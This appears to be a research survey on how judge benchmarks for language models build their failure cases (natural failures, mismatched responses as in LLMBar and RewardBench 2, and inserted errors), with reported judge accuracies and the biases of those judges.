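# Natural and synthetic failure cases in benchmarks for AI judges

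## Judges, judge benchmarks and the origin of failure cases

Developers of language models need to know how good their models' responses are, but human review is too slow and expensive to cover them all. They therefore leave much of the checking to other language models, called *judges*. A judge receives a prompt and one or more responses, and returns a verdict on the quality of the responses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. Developers have since used judges to rank models, select training data and monitor products.

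Judges make mistakes, so researchers test them too, usually with a *judge benchmark*, a set of responses with known correct verdicts. Some of the responses have to be bad, because otherwise a judge that approved everything would get a perfect score. These bad responses are the benchmark's *failure cases*. Benchmark makers can collect mistakes that models really made or create the mistakes themselves.

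### What a judge does

*JudgeStealer* (2026) briefly describes the two kinds of model that serve as judges. A prompted judge is a general language model that applies criteria written into its instructions. It is easy to adapt to a new task, but its verdicts may shift with the wording of the prompt. A reward model is trained on preference data to give any response a numerical score. Its criteria come from that data, and it usually gives no explanation for its scores.

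Either sort of judge can score a single response or compare two. Suppose the prompt is "What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation?" and the correct answer is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". In single-answer grading, the judge sees the question and one answer, and gives a score or a pass or fail. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out drawbacks to both methods. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models being compared, while single scores can miss subtle differences between two answers and tend to change when a different judge model is used.

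Pairwise verdicts also depend on which answer comes first. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then reversed their order, it gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. A common remedy is to run each pair in both orders and average the results, as *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) does. The paper also converts single scores into pairwise preferences by checking which response scored higher, so that results from the two methods can be compared.

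A judge may also get a reference answer, which in the example would be the true title. A reference can prevent many errors even when the judge writes it. On ten mathematics questions, each judged twice with the order of the answers swapped, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments. When it was shown a solution it had written separately, it did so in 3 of 20.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

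The *gold label* is the verdict that a benchmark counts as correct. It may rest on human votes or on a fact that anyone can check, such as the title on a dissertation's first page. *Accuracy* is the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches the gold label. Most of the judge benchmarks in *PRIMEAPE*'s overview (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) consist of pairs. JudgeBench has 620 and RewardBench has 2,985. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate on pairs with a clear winner.

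When the judge grades responses one at a time, accuracy lumps together two different mistakes. Imagine a benchmark of 100 bad and 100 good answers, with these verdicts from the judge:

| | Judge flags it as bad | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Good answers | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The judge is right 70 + 90 = 160 times out of 200, an accuracy of 80%. Its *detection rate*, the share of bad answers that it flags, is 70%. Its *false alarm rate*, the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, is 10%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these same error rates as an example, under other names. Their positive class is the correct response, so their "specificity" is the detection rate and their "sensitivity" is one minus the false alarm rate. (Where the positive class is the bad response, "sensitivity"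 means the detection rate.)

Passing bad answers raises the reported share of good ones, and failing good answers lowers it. In the table the judge passes 120 of 200 answers, so anyone who trusted it would report that 60% are good when only 50% are. Lee and colleagues show that a judge with these error rates overstates quality when fewer than 75% of the answers are good, and understates it above that point.

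A detection rate alone is a poor measure of a judge, because a judge that flags everything scores 100%. In *C2-Faith* (2026), a test with errors planted in chains of reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest detection rate of three judges but also wrongly flagged 29.6% of the unaltered chains.

### One question, three bad answers

A benchmark maker who wants bad answers to the question about Kalai's dissertation could end up with any of these:

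| Failure case | Answer | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural failure | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", CMU, 2002 | Title and year are false |
| Mismatched response | Adam Kalai finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. | True, but contains no title |
| Corrupted response | "Probabilistic and off-line methods in machine learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2001 | One word of the title is false |

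A *natural failure* is a bad response that a model produced while attempting the task under ordinary conditions. The one in the table is a real response from GPT-4o. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports putting the question to three popular models in May 2025, without web search. None gave the right title or year. DeepSeek's answer placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, and Llama's placed it at MIT in 2007.

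The mismatched and corrupted answers are invented for illustration. Both are *synthetic failures*, meaning that someone made them bad on purpose. A *mismatched response* is a response to one prompt, but the benchmark presents it as the answer to another. The mismatched answer in the table would be a good reply to "Where and when did Adam Kalai finish his doctorate?" A *corrupted response* is a good response into which a person, a script or a model has inserted an error.

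The origin of a wrong answer does not determine how hard it is to catch, and synthetic failure cases are not necessarily easy. A judge that checks whether the answer gives a title will reject the mismatched answer, but one that only checks whether each statement is true will accept it. The corrupted answer differs from the correct one by a single word, so a judge without access to the real title has little basis for rejecting it. The same judge would have as much trouble with GPT-4o's answer, which sounds just as much like a dissertation.

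Benchmark makers can raise the difficulty of any kind of case by *adversarial filtering*, which means running a chosen judge over the candidates and keeping only those it gets wrong. They can also change the difficulty by accident, through *construction artefacts*. These are traces of how a case was made, such as an odd length or style, that affect verdicts but are not the intended error. For example, if every corrupted answer were slightly shorter than its original, a judge that favours longer answers would score well without detecting the errors.

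### Natural, semi-natural and synthetic origin

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), an October 2026 meta-study of benchmarks for hallucination detection, gives the fullest account of the division by origin. Hallucination detection is the task of finding fluent statements in a model's output that the evidence does not support. Belikova and Rykov call origin "provenance" and separate it from the kinds of error that a benchmark's labels distinguish and from the unit being judged (a whole response, a claim or a stretch of text). They recognise three origins.

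- In natural benchmarks, researchers collect model outputs from the intended task and look for the errors afterwards. Nobody decides in advance which error should occur. This comes closest to real use, but the rate and form of the errors are hard to control.
- Semi-natural benchmarks contain a model's own errors, produced under conditions that make errors likely. The makers of PsiloQA withhold the text that a model needs to answer the question, and those of HaluEval-Wild pick real user queries that are likely to trip models up. A researcher who gathered a thousand questions about obscure dissertations because models get them wrong would be collecting *semi-natural failures*.
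- In synthetic benchmarks, the makers create the error or the adverse condition directly. FAVA-Bench has factual errors inserted into text, and HaluEval has hallucinated responses that a model wrote to order. The makers can cover the errors they care about in the proportions they want, at the risk of artefacts.

Origin matters to the score because of what a score is. Belikova and Rykov write the expected score of a detector *d* on a benchmark *B* as an average over the benchmark's cases. Without their terms for evidence and for converting output formats, it reads

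$$S(d;B) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\ell)\sim D_B}\big[\mu(d(x,y),\,\ell)\big].$$

*S* is the detector's average score over many cases drawn from the benchmark's stock $D_B$. Each case has a prompt *x*, a response *y* and a gold label *ℓ*, and the scoring rule *μ* compares the detector's verdict $d(x,y)$ with *ℓ*. If *μ* gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, *S* is accuracy. For the counts above, it is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.80.

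The score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, and the choice of failure cases affects it through $D_B$. If the 100 bad answers in the table were replaced with another 100, of which the same judge catches only 40, *S* would drop to 0.65 even though the judge had not changed. Belikova and Rykov therefore allow scores from two benchmarks to be compared directly only where the cases, labels, units and scoring rules are sufficiently alike.

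Their study covers only hallucination detection, whereas judges also assess helpfulness, safety, style and instruction following. The division still applies to judges, because prompted judges are one class of detector in the study and none of the three definitions requires the error to be a false statement. Mismatched responses fit a little awkwardly, since the text itself may be a genuine and successful model output. They count as synthetic because the failure lies in the pairing, which someone constructed.

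The word "synthetic" has other uses in this literature. In the overview by Mikhailov and colleagues, it refers to the origin of the reference annotations rather than of the responses. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) uses it for any model-written solution, as opposed to the work of real students. GPT-4o's wrong title would also be synthetic in that sense.

### Why anyone makes failures on purpose

Natural failures are easy to obtain because models produce them every day, but they are hard to label reliably. When a benchmark maker takes two ordinary outputs for the same prompt and asks people which is worse, the people often disagree. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, crowdworkers chose between two outputs, and a held-out annotator matched the majority vote of three others 66% of the time. Random guessing would match it 50% of the time, and these 16 annotators had been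 selected from a pool of 34 by screening.

The matching figure for MT-Bench, the question set of Zheng and colleagues, is 63%. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) cites both figures as the reason for building pairs with an objective winner, and compares both with a baseline of 50%. That baseline is wrong for the 63%, which counts ties as a possible verdict, so that chance agreement is 33%. Without ties, agreement rises to 81%, against a chance level of 50%. People therefore agree fairly well when they see a winner, but dropping the ties shrinks the MT-Bench sample from 721 votes to 479, so in a good share of ordinary pairs at least one person sees no winner.

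Annotators still disagree in newer work. Those who ranked long research reports for *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussing the disputed cases. The benchmark excludes the cases they could not resolve. People also sometimes change their own judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their own comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. The figure was 58.6% where they had first called one response only slightly better. The sample is small (75 comparisons), but it suggests that part of the disagreement comes from the pairs themselves and would remain even with better-chosen annotators.

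Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that human verdicts may themselves be a poor standard, since researchers often give annotators vague criteria and define the same criterion differently from one study to the next. A judge's verdict that differs from such a label may be a mistake, or it may match the view of a reasonable minority. The label on a manufactured failure doesn't depend on annotators' votes, because whoever created the failure, for example by writing "off-line" into Kalai's title, knows that the answer is wrong and why.

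The other reason is that severe failures are rare. If one response in a thousand contains a severe failure, someone who wants 100 of them must search about 100,000 responses, and a judge with a false alarm rate of 1% would also flag nearly a thousand good responses. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, had this problem at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. The failures they most wanted to catch, such as mishandling a student in crisis, were too infrequent in real traffic to measure directly, so they built 570 severe cases, between 12 and 79 for each of 21 judges, and had people confirm every one.

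After tuning, the judges flagged all 570 cases. This result shows that they still catch blatant violations, which is what the team wanted to know, but it doesn't measure how often they catch moderate or borderline ones. Rohlfs and colleagues add that their synthetic cases may underrepresent contested or culturally specific failures that would appear in real traffic.

In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) make the broadest recent case for writing failures on purpose. They study models that answer questions about images. They note that a random sample of a model's outputs represents its behaviour but contains few examples of the rarer errors, and that it goes out of date as newer models replace the one that produced it. So they had people write false answers, one type of error at a time. Annotators agreed more on these answers than on randomly sampled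 model outputs.

There is still disagreement about how well a judge's score on synthetic failures predicts its performance on natural ones. The best argument for requiring natural failures is that a judge in use will face the errors models actually make, and a high score on synthetic errors may not carry over to those. The best argument for synthetic failures is that their creators know exactly what is wrong with each case and can produce enough rare, severe failures to measure whether a judge catches them.

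## Responses written for a different prompt

The easiest way to make a bad response is to reuse a good one from another prompt. How hard it is to catch depends mostly on how similar the two prompts are. A judge can usually reject a randomly chosen response by its topic alone, but responses to closely related prompts have fooled judges that did well on models' ordinary mistakes.

### Random replies and constant answers

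Chatbot researchers used replies from other conversations as wrong replies years before language models served as judges. They needed both true and wrong replies to train and test programs that match replies to conversations, but their datasets held real conversations, each with one true reply and no wrong ones. *Avoiding Echo-Responses in a Retrieval-Based Conversation System* (2017) explains that a reply drawn at random from a large and varied collection is almost always inappropriate. *Strategy of the Negative Sampling for Training Retrieval-Based Dialogue Systems* (2018) describes a test in which a program is given one true reply and nine wrong ones, and succeeds if it ranks the true reply near the top.

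Tests that use random replies as failure cases are easy because those replies often share no words with the conversation, so a program can reject them without following what anyone said. For *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020), Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues had annotators write irrelevant replies that reuse words from the conversation, five for each of 11,429 conversations. In one conversation, a speaker boasts that push-ups are "a piece of cake", and an irrelevant reply offers the other speaker some cake before the gym. Their classifier, pretrained on 727 million Reddit conversations, told true replies from random ones with 88.27% accuracy but did much worse on the crafted replies. The annotators wrote the crafted replies for the conversation at hand, so these are not mismatched responses, but the drop suggests that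 the random replies were easy to reject because they were so far off topic.

Other researchers also borrowed replies but chose them more carefully, and used them for training rather than testing. *PONE* (2020) draws a batch of random replies, measures how similar each is to the true one, and is most likely to select the closest. *Avoiding Echo-Responses* uses a model to select replies. It trains the first model on random pairs, then trains the next on wrong replies that the first scored almost as highly as the true ones. The best-known benchmark of mismatched responses for AI judges combines the two methods by picking near neighbours and then keeping those that a model misjudges.

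*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested whether judges would accept dummy responses to 400 trivia questions. Each judge saw the question, the reference answers and a response, and had to reply "correct" or "incorrect". In three of the tests, the response was always "Yes", always "Sure", or a copy of the question, respectively. Judges mostly rejected the copied question but were less reliable on "Yes" and "Sure". Llama-2 70B marked a significant number of these dummy responses correct, even though it agreed fairly well with people on real answers. Thakur and colleagues suspect that a judge may grade the reference answer instead when the response gives it nothing to compare, but they did not test this.

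General leniency could explain part of it. In the same paper, Thakur and colleagues fit a simple model in which a judge reaches the right verdict with probability $P_c$ and otherwise replies "correct" with probability $P_+$. Such a judge passes a wrong answer with probability $(1-P_c)P_+$. The fitted values are 0.66 and 0.99 for Llama-2 70B, which gives 34%, and 0.87 and 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, which gives 9%. By this estimate, Llama-2 70B passes about a third of real wrong answers, and its approval of "Sure" may reflect the same leniency.

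A judge that accepts constant answers, which are the same for every prompt, has a defect worth fixing. Rejecting them is very little evidence that a judge is reliable, so they are useful only as a basic check.

### How LLMBar borrows a near miss

In 2023, Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 response pairs that each have an objective winner. In each pair, one response follows the given instruction and the other doesn't. The pairs fall into five subsets, and the last four make up the Adversarial set.

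| Subset | Pairs | Source of the bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | Existing preference datasets, filtered and edited |
| Neighbor | 134 | An answer to a similar instruction in the same dataset |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a similar instruction written by GPT-4 |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, told to write a good-looking but unhelpful answer |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers, by hand |

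The Neighbor and GPTInst subsets contain the mismatched responses, with 226 pairs in total. GPTOut is also synthetic, but GPT-4 wrote its bad responses for the same prompts they appear under. Manual uses ideas from the other three Adversarial subsets.

To make a Neighbor pair, Zeng and colleagues start with an instruction $I$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and look for the most similar instruction that is not too similar:

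$$I' = \underset{I''\in\mathcal{D},\ \mathrm{sim}(I,I'')<\epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{sim}(I,I'').$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity between the two instructions' embeddings, the lists of numbers in which a model encodes their meaning. Instructions that mean nearly the same thing have a higher similarity, and ε sets the upper limit. Suppose the limit is 0.90 and three candidates score 0.95, 0.85 and 0.40 (invented numbers). The search skips the first because it may be the same request in other words, in which case its answer would also be a good answer to $I$. It returns the second. The third would have given an easy mismatch of the kind the chatbot researchers used.

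An instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small early model, writes the good response by answering the true instruction. The bad response is the dataset's own answer to the neighbour $I'$, written by a stronger model (text-davinci-003 or ChatGPT) or by a person. The good response therefore tends to look less polished than the bad one. Zeng and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to know whether superficial polish distracts judges.

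The pairs then go through adversarial filtering. Four judges built on ChatGPT compare the two responses in both orders, giving eight verdicts per pair. If more than half of the verdicts favour the correct response, the researchers drop the pair. They check the remaining pairs by hand, repairing flawed ones and discarding any they can't repair.

In one example, the instruction is "Calculate the surface area of a cube from the given side length 4." The search finds a neighbour, "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?" LLaMA-7B answers the original with "144", and the dataset's answer to the neighbour is a short explanation ending in the formula 6*s*². The pair passes the ChatGPT filter. A researcher then notices that 144 is wrong, since 6 × 4² = 96, and corrects it. In the finished pair, the good response is "96" and the bad one is the explanation, which has no numerical answer.

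The ChatGPT judges saw this pair before the researchers edited it, when both responses were bad, and a judge could reasonably choose a correct formula over a false number. Their choice therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT would also reject "96". More generally, ChatGPT may not misjudge the final versions of pairs that were edited after filtering.

GPTInst uses neighbouring instructions written by GPT-4 rather than retrieved by a search. GPT-4 is told to write an instruction whose correct answer is as similar as possible to the original's correct answer, but wrong for the original. For example, one original instruction is to explain the phrase "smaller fish to fry", and the bad response explains "bigger fish to fry". ChatGPT almost always failed to write such instructions. GPT-4 succeeded, but often by swapping a phrase for its counterpart, so the GPTInst neighbours are less varied than the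 retrieved ones.

GPT-4 also had difficulty writing subtly unhelpful answers for GPTOut, and most of its attempts were either correct or obviously bad. One of the retained answers responds to "Make up a nickname for me" with "Nickname". Zeng and colleagues caution that GPT-4 may have an unfair advantage when judging answers it wrote. One Manual pair responds to a question about what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The good response says in one sentence that there was an independence referendum, while the bad one gives a paragraph of background on the region without mentioning the vote.

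Two of the paper's authors who had not curated the pairs judged a sample of 80 and agreed on 57 of 60 Adversarial pairs and 18 of 20 Natural ones. The sample is small and the annotators were experts, but the mismatches that were hard for AI judges were not ambiguous to these readers.

### What the judges scored

Zeng and colleagues ran each prompted judge on every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

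| Judge | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 96.0 | 85.4 | 89.7 | 72.3 | 83.7 |
| PaLM 2, plain prompt | 82.0 | 51.1 | 66.8 | 62.8 | 62.0 |
| LLaMA-2 70B, plain prompt | 77.0 | 19.0 | 25.5 | 55.3 | 30.4 |
| ChatGPT, plain prompt | 79.0 | 17.9 | 29.3 | 43.6 | 37.0 |
| Reward model, preferences from models | 68.0 | 17.9 | 20.7 | 59.6 | 26.1 |
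| Reward model, preferences from people | 70.0 | 38.1 | 30.4 | 51.1 | 32.6 |

With a plain prompt that asked only which output was better for the instruction, GPT-4 got 93.5% of the Natural pairs right but only 64.2% of the Neighbor pairs. The order of the responses explains little of this gap, because GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 89.6% of Neighbor pairs. The remaining 10.4% each count as half right and contribute 5.2 points, so GPT-4 was right in both orders on 59.0% of the pairs and chose the answer to the other instruction in both orders on 30.6%.

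Weaker judges did far worse than chance on Neighbor pairs. The reward model trained on preferences from language models chose correctly in 68.0% of Natural pairs but 17.9% of Neighbor pairs. A judge that couldn't tell the responses apart would score about 50%, so this one must have reacted to some feature of the bad responses, most likely their polish.

The judge's prompt made a large difference. When Zeng and colleagues added rules telling the judge to prioritize following the instruction precisely over detail and other virtues, GPT-4's accuracy on Neighbor rose from 64.2% to 78.7%. The best prompt also had GPT-4 write a short list of questions to check and its own reference answer. This prompt reduced the gap between Natural and Neighbor from 29.3 points to 10.6. Much of the original gap therefore came from how GPT-4 interpreted "better", rather than from an inability to detect that a response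 missed the instruction. Asking GPT-4 to reason before its verdict didn't help. With the rules in place, reasoning lowered its Neighbor accuracy to 75.0%, and the researchers observed that the written reasoning often favored the better-looking response even more.

The same change of prompt shifted GPT-4's worst subset from Neighbor under the plain prompt to GPTOut, at 72.3%, under the best one. The difficulty ranking of these synthetic cases therefore depended on the prompt, even for a single judge model.

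### Why the gap does not isolate origin

The two subsets differ in at least three ways besides whether their failures are natural or mismatched, so that distinction alone may not explain the gap between 93.5% and 64.2%.

The Natural set contains pairs sampled from AlpacaFarm and LLMEval², a collection drawn from 15 older preference datasets. Its makers discarded or rewrote pairs without an objective winner. In one discarded pair, the instruction asks for a yes-or-no question, and the responses are "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?", with the first labeled as better. No judge could do better than guess on such a pair, so removing it makes the set easier.

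The researchers rewrote some cases heavily. One AlpacaFarm instruction asked the model to "invert" the sentence "The trees were covered with snow." One response negated the sentence and the other swapped the trees and the snow. The researchers changed the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion, wrote the correct answer themselves ("Covered with snow were the trees"), and kept the negation as the bad response. The negation was a fair reading of the original instruction, so the bad response in this Natural set case was, strictly speaking, written for a different prompt.

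The subsets also differ in how they match the responses for quality. In the pairs from AlpacaFarm, LLaMA-7B wrote both responses before any editing. In Neighbor, its answer is paired with one from a stronger source, so a judge that favors polish loses much more accuracy there than in Natural. A benchmark maker could create the same difference in polish without mismatching, by pairing a strong model's natural failure with a weak model's plain but correct answer.

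Only the Adversarial pairs went through the filter. It removed most of the pairs that ChatGPT judged correctly, which largely explains ChatGPT's 17.9% on Neighbor. The other judges were not used in the filtering, but PaLM 2 still scored 31 points lower on Neighbor than on Natural, so the pairs are not hard only for ChatGPT. The filter may still have affected some of the other judges indirectly. The filter's ChatGPT judges came from the AlpacaFarm project, which also supplied the reward model trained on language models' preferences. That reward model scored 17.9% on Neighbor, while the matching model trained on human preferences scored 38.1%.

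A cleaner comparison would use the same instructions and good responses throughout, take both kinds of bad response from equally capable models, and omit the filter. LLMBar was not designed for that comparison, but it shows that judges can find it hard to reject a response written for a different prompt, and that a judge can do well on ordinary pairs while systematically preferring polished responses to relevant ones.

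### Scores from 2025 and 2026

LLMBar soon became part of larger tests. *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used test of reward models, describes its Chat Hard section as covering trick questions and "subtly different instruction responses". For its successor, *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made new cases by the same method. In the 495 cases of its Focus section, a language model slightly rewrites a user's prompt, and the responses to the changed prompt are off-topic or otherwise wrong for the original. Each case has one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still uses this format, showing a judge all four responses in shuffled order and asking for the best.

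Unlike LLMBar, the Focus section has no filter, and its makers checked the method by hand rather than every case. *RewardBench 2* also has a section on precise instruction following. There, the bad responses are models' own failures to meet a constraint such as avoiding the letter "u", and a program checks each one. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Judge | Focus | Precise instruction following | Math |
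|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 66.3 | 77.6 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 95.4 | 37.2 | 70.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1 | 54.4 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86.2 | 41.9 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 |

Reward models scored far below chance on Neighbor in 2023, but they now do better on Focus than the general models from Google and Anthropic. All 21 leading judges that Malik and colleagues list also now score higher on Focus, which uses mismatched responses, than on precise instruction following, which uses models' own failures. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a response's origin either, because precise instruction following can involve counting letters, which is hard for language models whoever wrote the text. But it contradicts any rule that mismatched responses are harder to judge than natural failures, just as LLMBar contradicts the opposite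 rule.

Judges also rank differently on Focus than on the other sections. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, has the highest Math score of the 21 judges but the lowest Focus score.

There is reason to doubt the highest Focus score, which belongs to the 8B Skywork reward model. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looked for wrong gold labels in seven benchmarks by comparing the verdicts of 114 models. If stronger models agree with a label less often than weaker ones do, the label is probably wrong. On preference benchmarks, most reward models showed nothing unusual on such cases, but the Skywork model agreed with the suspect labels 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel consider two explanations: the model's training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its makers may have tuned it too closely to them. Other reward models also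 exceed 95% on Focus, so the reversal doesn't depend on Skywork alone.

The same audit found that when benchmarks use mismatched responses, a construction rule can mark a response as the winner because it fits the assigned topic or format, even when the other response serves the user better. In a Neighbor pair, this would happen if the neighbour's answer also satisfied the original instruction. LLMBar guards against that with a similarity ceiling and a check of every pair, while Focus relies on its construction method alone.

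Newer results on LLMBar come mainly from small judges. *VERA* (2026) introduces a training method that uses a judge's internal activations to estimate which of its verdicts are reliable. On LLMBar's adversarial test, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge scored 64.95% with this method, compared with 59.63% under the better of two standard training methods. The 14-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 57.05% to 70.18%. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions with checkable answers, the 8B judge's scores under the same methods differed by less than 0.2 points. LLMBar therefore still separates judges of this size, some of them better than JudgeBench does.

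Taking a majority vote among judges doesn't solve the problem. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026), the majority verdict of five judges was wrong on 37.1% of LLMBar items, the highest error rate among the paper's five benchmarks. The rate was 21.0% on LLMEval², one of the sources of the Natural set. Voting removes errors that judges make independently, but not those caused by a shared bias toward polished responses. The paper also introduces a score for how far to trust each verdict. Even on the half of LLMBar items whose verdicts this score rated most trustworthy, the panel was wrong 23.8% of the time.

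*VERA*'s small judges and the 2025 models in *RewardBench 2* don't represent the strongest judges of late 2026. With a good prompt, GPT-4 already averaged 82.8% on the Adversarial subsets in 2023, so today's best models may make few errors on them.

### When the reference belongs to another question

A mismatch can also occur in the material a judge uses for grading. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told thirteen judges to grade by the reference provided. The gold label then marks a response as correct if it agrees with the reference, even if both are false.

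The two main kinds of swap are random and plausible. A random swap replaces the reference answer with another of the same type, such as another person's name, from the same dataset. A plausible swap replaces it with a wrong but sensible answer written by GPT-5. For example, when the original reference is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the random swap is Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, and the plausible swap is Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. Each judge graded two responses, one matching the original reference and one matching the swapped reference. It graded both against the original first, then against the swap.

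The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the swapped reference replaced the original. NQ-Open contains general-knowledge questions and SciQ contains science questions.

| Judge | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 33.4 | 3.5 | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.9 | 5.8 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
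| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 2.1 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Random swaps caused larger losses than plausible ones for every judge here, and also on the other two datasets. The most common mistake was to reject a response that matched the swapped reference. The judges seem to have relied on their prior knowledge instead of the reference. When Lee, Hwang and colleagues used a judge's own wrong answer as the swapped reference, the loss almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the procedure when the reference matched their own answer. Asking GPT-4o to reason first reduced its loss on plausible swaps but raised its loss on random SciQ swaps from 48.7 points to 66.2.

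Judges can easily assess a response taken from a very different prompt, but they have trouble applying an unrelated reference answer. Both results could arise because judges reject answers that look absurd. Rejection is correct for a random response, but it is a mistake when the response matches a random reference.

Whether a judge is wrong to disregard an absurd reference depends on what the judge is used for. Lee, Hwang and colleagues argue that a judge should follow its reference because facts change and a model's knowledge may be out of date. That is a good reason when the facts are recent, but references also contain mistakes, and a judge that questioned Joyce John II might help whoever maintains the dataset. These scores measure a judge's ability to follow a reference, which is a different skill from spotting a bad response.

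### How often models answer the wrong prompt

Nobody seems to have published how often deployed assistants answer a prompt other than the one they received. The nearest figures come from Thakur and colleagues, who sorted a small Llama model's wrong answers to trivia questions by type. The model named the wrong person or thing in 86.9% of them and gave only part of the required answer in 37.3% (the types can overlap). Another 1.23% fell into a category for everything else, illustrated by an apology for not knowing. An answer to a different question would most likely fall there. This was a base model without chat training, so the figures are a rough guide at best, but they suggest that complete mismatches are rare.

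The near misses in LLMBar resemble more common errors that models make naturally. A model that overlooked the words "side length 4" could answer with the cube formula, and one that misread an idiom could explain the wrong fish. Such a response is on topic and may be entirely true, but it misses a detail of the request. Judges also have trouble with natural errors of this sort. In the trivia data, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong thing but only 33.9% of those that were not specific enough.

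To catch a near miss, a judge has to compare the response with the exact wording of the prompt and give that comparison the most weight. Zeng and colleagues tested this ability more directly by changing the prompt instead of the response. They took existing pairs, searched for a lexical constraint that the plainer response satisfied and the better-looking one did not, and added it to the instruction as its first priority. Both responses had been written for the original prompt, so the plainer one fitted the new prompt only by luck. GPT-4 scored 46.6% with the added rules and 55.6% with the best prompt, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

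How much a judge's bias toward polished writing matters in practice depends on which responses it compares. In Neighbor, the judge usually compares a weak model's correct answer with a stronger writer's irrelevant one, and a developer who ranks a small model against a large one may see the same contrast. A developer who compares several outputs of one model will see it less often, because those outputs tend to be equally polished, so the bias should do less harm than the judge's Neighbor score suggests.

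## Errors inserted into good responses

A corrupted response, unlike a mismatched one, answers the right prompt and is mostly correct, so the judge has to find the one altered detail. Benchmark makers can compare the judge's verdict on the altered response with its verdict on the original. This comparison is fair only if the error is real and nothing else that matters has changed, and both conditions are hard to guarantee.

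### Fixed edits and model-written errors

People can insert errors by hand, as OpenAI's contractors did with bugs for CriticGPT, a model that reviews code. Most benchmark makers now automate this, either by applying a fixed edit or by asking a model to write the error.

A fixed edit is a rule that a script applies to a good response, such as changing a number, swapping a name or adding a negation. The gold label follows from the rule, because if the original was right and the script changed a fact, the edited copy is wrong.

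A script that inserts errors by fixed rules can accidentally add a second error that is easier to detect, or add no error at all. If it multiplies the first number in "Take 500 mg twice a day, 1,000 mg in total" by ten, the new dose is wrong but also contradicts the total, so a judge can reject the response by arithmetic alone. If the script finds no number to change, the copy is identical to the original, and if it replaces "Lyon" with "Marseille" in a list of French cities, the list is still true. Fixed edits barely change a response's length, but a mechanical negation can leave a clumsy sentence that reveals the edit.

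When a model writes the error, it receives the prompt, an instruction to write a plausible but wrong response, and usually the good response. It outputs a complete new text. The gold label is based on the assumption that the model followed the instruction.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) prompted a model to reverse a cause and its effect, leave out a crucial detail, swap a name or number, or reverse a logical condition. In one example, a response gives a database command that deletes inactive accounts. The altered version omits the condition "inactive", so the command would delete every account. A script could also remove words, but it couldn't identify the crucial ones.

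The model does not always succeed in inserting an error. Annotators checked 96 of the altered responses and found that 92.2% of those to difficult technical prompts were wrong, but only 59.4% of those to creative writing prompts were, perhaps because a change such as a different name may not harm a story. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore left creative writing out of their main results.

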